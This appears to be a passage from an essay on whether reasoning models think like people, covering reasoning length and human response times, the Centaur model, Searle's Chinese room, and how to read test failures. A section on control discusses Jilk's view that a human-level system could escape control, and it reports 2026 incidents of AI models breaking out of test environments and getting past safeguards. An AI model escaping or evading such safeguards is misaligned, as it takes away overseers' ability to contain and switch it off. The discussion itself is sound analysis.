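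Question length could also explain some of the correlation. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people took longer over longer questions, with a correlation of 0.67. A clear relationship remained for the model GPT-OSS-120B after the effect of length was removed. The relationship doesn't hold for every task, however. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found it for o4-mini but found no general match between models' reasoning length and human response times.

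Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, made GPT-OSS-120B reason more, reason less or answer with no written reasoning. Its accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The researchers suspect that models write more about hard problems because the hard problems in their training data came with longer solutions. If so, the models may be reproducing that pattern when they write more, without doing extra work on the problem.

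The experiment shows that the model often didn't need its written reasoning, which makes the length of that reasoning a doubtful measure of effort. Length may still be related to difficulty, though. Hu and Wang compared easier and harder sums, such as those with and without carrying, and the models wrote longer reasoning for the harder kind in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people down significantly when the sums used numerals but not when they used words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. The 48 comparisons are really 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, which hardly changed how much the models wrote about arithmetic. Still, a general habit of writing at length doesn't easily explain such a specific pattern.

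Hu and Wang also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained smaller models to copy the written reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models still wrote at length, but their average correlation with human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. Imitating long solutions doesn't seem to be enough to produce the full effect.

Models can struggle with the same problems as people and still respond to difficulty differently. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalyzed data from de Varda and colleagues' study and found such a difference in ARC puzzles. When people tried the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27 percent longer than failed ones. For models, failed attempts contained about 26 percent more reasoning than successful ones. Many people seem to have failed because they gave up early, while the models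 kept writing without solving the puzzle. Each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the result for models compares different models on the same puzzle. The contrast did not appear in a test of relational reasoning, where successful attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analyzed them separately.

De Varda and colleagues replied to critics that the correlation is worth explaining even if it doesn't reveal a shared procedure. De Varda told MIT News that a model's written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when its answer is right, so the real computation probably happens elsewhere in the network. On that view, the length of the text indicates how demanding a problem is for the model, but its content is not a reliable record of the steps the model took.

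### Centaur and the limits of prediction

A model that can predict what people will do in almost any experiment may still not work as people do. Centaur is the most ambitious test so far of what such predictions show about cognition. To make it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Llama 3.1 70B further on the results of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They trained it only to predict each participant's next choice.

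They then tested Centaur on people and experiments outside its training data. Centaur had trained on a version of the two-step task in which participants choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then choose an alien who may give them treasure. In one test, it had to predict choices in a new version about magic carpets. Another test added a third option to a task that had two in the training data. The table shows the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made, converted from the published scores.

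| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Existing psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Two-step task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the two-step task by itself. Some of its runs looked like those of people who repeat rewarded choices, some like those of people who plan ahead, and others like a mixture. Its uncertainty about a choice was a good predictor of how long people took to make it. Its internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did, although nobody had trained it on brain scans.

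Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that matching human performance doesn't show that Centaur makes decisions as people do. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to explain a machine's behavior with a theory of human thought just because the behavior looks human. Training a model to predict human choices makes its choices look human, whatever procedure it uses.

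Psychologists have long known that people take longer over a choice when it is less certain which option they will pick. A model that predicts how often people pick each option will be more uncertain when they are more evenly split, so its uncertainty will be related to their response times. Centaur itself doesn't take longer over those choices.

Da Pelo and colleagues also list four features of human decision-making in the two-step task, based on theories of how people learn from rewards. They judge that Centaur has only one, the ability to keep information from the first choice until the outcome. It doesn't update its network after each reward, has no human-like limit on memory and, they say, has no explicit mechanism for planning with the odds of reaching each planet. The list is a useful statement of what a shared procedure would require, though its value depends on how good those theories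 are. The researchers also inferred the lack of a planning mechanism from Centaur's general design, without searching the network for one.

Their own experiments are weaker. They gave five general-purpose language models information about the two-step task and found that the models predicted human choices almost as well as Centaur did. The models typically assigned a probability of 56 to 58 percent to the choice a person made, compared with 60 percent for Centaur. However, the information included which aliens would give treasure in the current round, which the human players couldn't know. Without it, two of the models fell to 50 and 51 percent, close to chance. The original result therefore isn't good evidence that general-purpose models can match Centaur on equal terms.

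The experiment with brain data has a similar problem. General-purpose models produced activity levels for 14 brain regions that correlated with real scans at up to 0.93. But the instructions included an example of typical activity levels, and a model could score well by repeating it every time. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this and say the experiment isn't a replication of the Centaur study. The experiment does show that some measures of similarity to the brain can easily produce high numbers.

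Making a task harder gives clearer evidence of a difference between a model and people. Vankov and colleagues cite a test in which Centaur repeated a series of digits. People can usually repeat about seven, but Centaur repeated 256 without a mistake, so its memory for the digits doesn't have human limits.

A model that works differently from people can still help psychologists find out how people work. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which participants chose between two products with ratings from four experts. They found choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple theory did not, and used those choices to improve the theory. In the new version, people weigh the number of good ratings against the opinion of the most reliable expert. It fits the data as well as Centaur does and, unlike Centaur, is simple enough to understand. Binz and colleagues call Centaur a step toward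 a unified theory of cognition and leave the unified theory to future research.

### From a shared procedure to understanding

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even establishing strong equivalence wouldn't show that a machine understands anything. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He uses the rulebook to choose which Chinese symbols to pass back, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle would be doing everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese. He concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

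Searle's argument applies to more machines than Block's. Block objects to a machine that only looks things up, so his objection might not apply to one with a better procedure. Searle's rulebook could contain any program, including one that follows the same steps as a Chinese speaker's mind.

A common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that someone who memorized the rulebook and worked outdoors would be the whole system, and would still understand no Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that the person would be running a second system that understood Chinese, even though the person didn't.

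This reply fits well with functionalism, a theory that the philosopher Hilary Putnam introduced in 1960. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, what it leads to and how it interacts with other states. Pain, for example, is the state that injury usually causes and that makes us want it to stop. If understanding is also defined by its role, then a computer with the right organization would understand, just as a person does.

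A functionalist doesn't have to accept every machine that gives the right answers. Block's machine has a very long list of conversations but no states that function as beliefs or intentions. Da Pelo and colleagues accuse Centaur's makers of assuming a cruder view, close to behaviorism, that only the outputs matter. Someone can also be a functionalist about understanding while doubting that functionalism explains consciousness, since a state might play the same role as pain without feeling like anything.

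More test questions can't settle whether the room understands Chinese, because Searle and the functionalists expect the same answers from it. Jilk therefore leaves the issue out of the protocol. If a system did well on viable questions in Chinese, an experimenter could conclude that it "compares favorably with human cognition", but not that it understood Chinese.

### When failure means that an ability is missing

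Failure can be as hard to interpret as success. Jilk notes that a pattern of failures may reveal a deep flaw in a system's design, or only that its training was too narrow. The system may also have misread a picture or misunderstood the instructions, and a researcher with an anthropocentric bias could easily overlook these causes.

Repeated failure is strong evidence of a missing ability under these conditions:

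- People succeed at the same task, so the questions have answers that a respondent can find.
- The system succeeds at similar questions that have the same format but don't require the ability.
- It keeps failing when researchers change the wording and format, give it practice examples and repeat the test.
- Its errors increase when a question demands more of the ability, and not just when the question gets longer or the picture gets more crowded.

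Suppose researchers want to know whether a system can count. They estimate that a system that can count would still fail 30 percent of their tests because of the format, while one that can't would fail 90 percent. A single failure is then three times as likely if the system can't count. Failures on five tests in unrelated formats are 3⁵, or 243, times as likely, and would raise confidence that it can't count from 50 percent to more than 99 percent. But if all five tests used small, blurry pictures, poor vision could explain every failure, and the five failures might be little stronger evidence than one.

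Even then, the conclusion applies only to the system as tested. A different harness might provide what was missing, and the next model might not have the weakness, as the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

### Human-level cognition and control

Jilk compares machines with people because a system that matched the human mind would probably escape human control, while one with a major gap in its cognition would have a blind spot that people could exploit. In Jilk's account, keeping control requires at least stopping a system from spreading and being able to switch it off.

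Ordinary experience suggests that how easily people can control a system depends on its surroundings as well as its abilities. Computer worms have no understanding of people, yet some have spread to millions of machines and proved very hard to remove. Prisons hold people who have every normal human ability. Jilk would point out that prisoners can't copy themselves, but neither can a program without access to another computer.

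A blind spot is also less useful than Jilk's argument assumes. People have to discover it in time, and it has to affect something the system needs to do. A system that can't judge distances in a photograph might still be able to steal a password. It might also work around a weakness by using a tool or persuading a person to help. In the incidents of 2026, AI models broke out of test environments. These incidents fell far short of a lasting escape, but they show that systems with clear weaknesses can get past particular safeguards.

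Jilk's argument is still a reason for caution, because a system with all the major human abilities would have fewer weaknesses for people to exploit. But no score on the protocol can establish that people are about to lose control of a system, or that their control is secure. The questions don't measure whether the system has access to money or other computers, how closely people are watching it, or whether it would try to escape. Engineers could learn more about those risks by testing the safeguards directly.

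### Whether people are the right comparison

Some researchers think comparing machines with people is the wrong goal. The 2026 *Science* article on the Turing test makes this argument about imitation. Aircraft designers don't try to match birds, and developers who aim for human-like performance may neglect useful abilities that people lack.

Others propose testing people and AI together, since many people use AI that way. In the results that *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* used to plan its study, the two together did slightly better than AI alone. The pair's result can't be predicted from separate scores for the person and the system. Suppose a doctor makes the right diagnosis 80 percent of the time. A system that is also right 80 percent of the time adds nothing if it makes exactly the same mistakes. But if the doctor always recognized the better answer when they disagreed,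 a system that is right only 70 percent of the time and makes unrelated mistakes could raise accuracy to 94 percent.

For a hospital that wants to give its doctors an assistant, testing a doctor and the system together is more useful than testing the system alone. But these joint tests are a poor guide to what the system could do without a doctor, because the doctor may be correcting its mistakes or doing the parts it can't. An employer who wants to automate a job completely needs to know how the system performs alone, as does anyone who shares Jilk's concern about machines acting outside human control.
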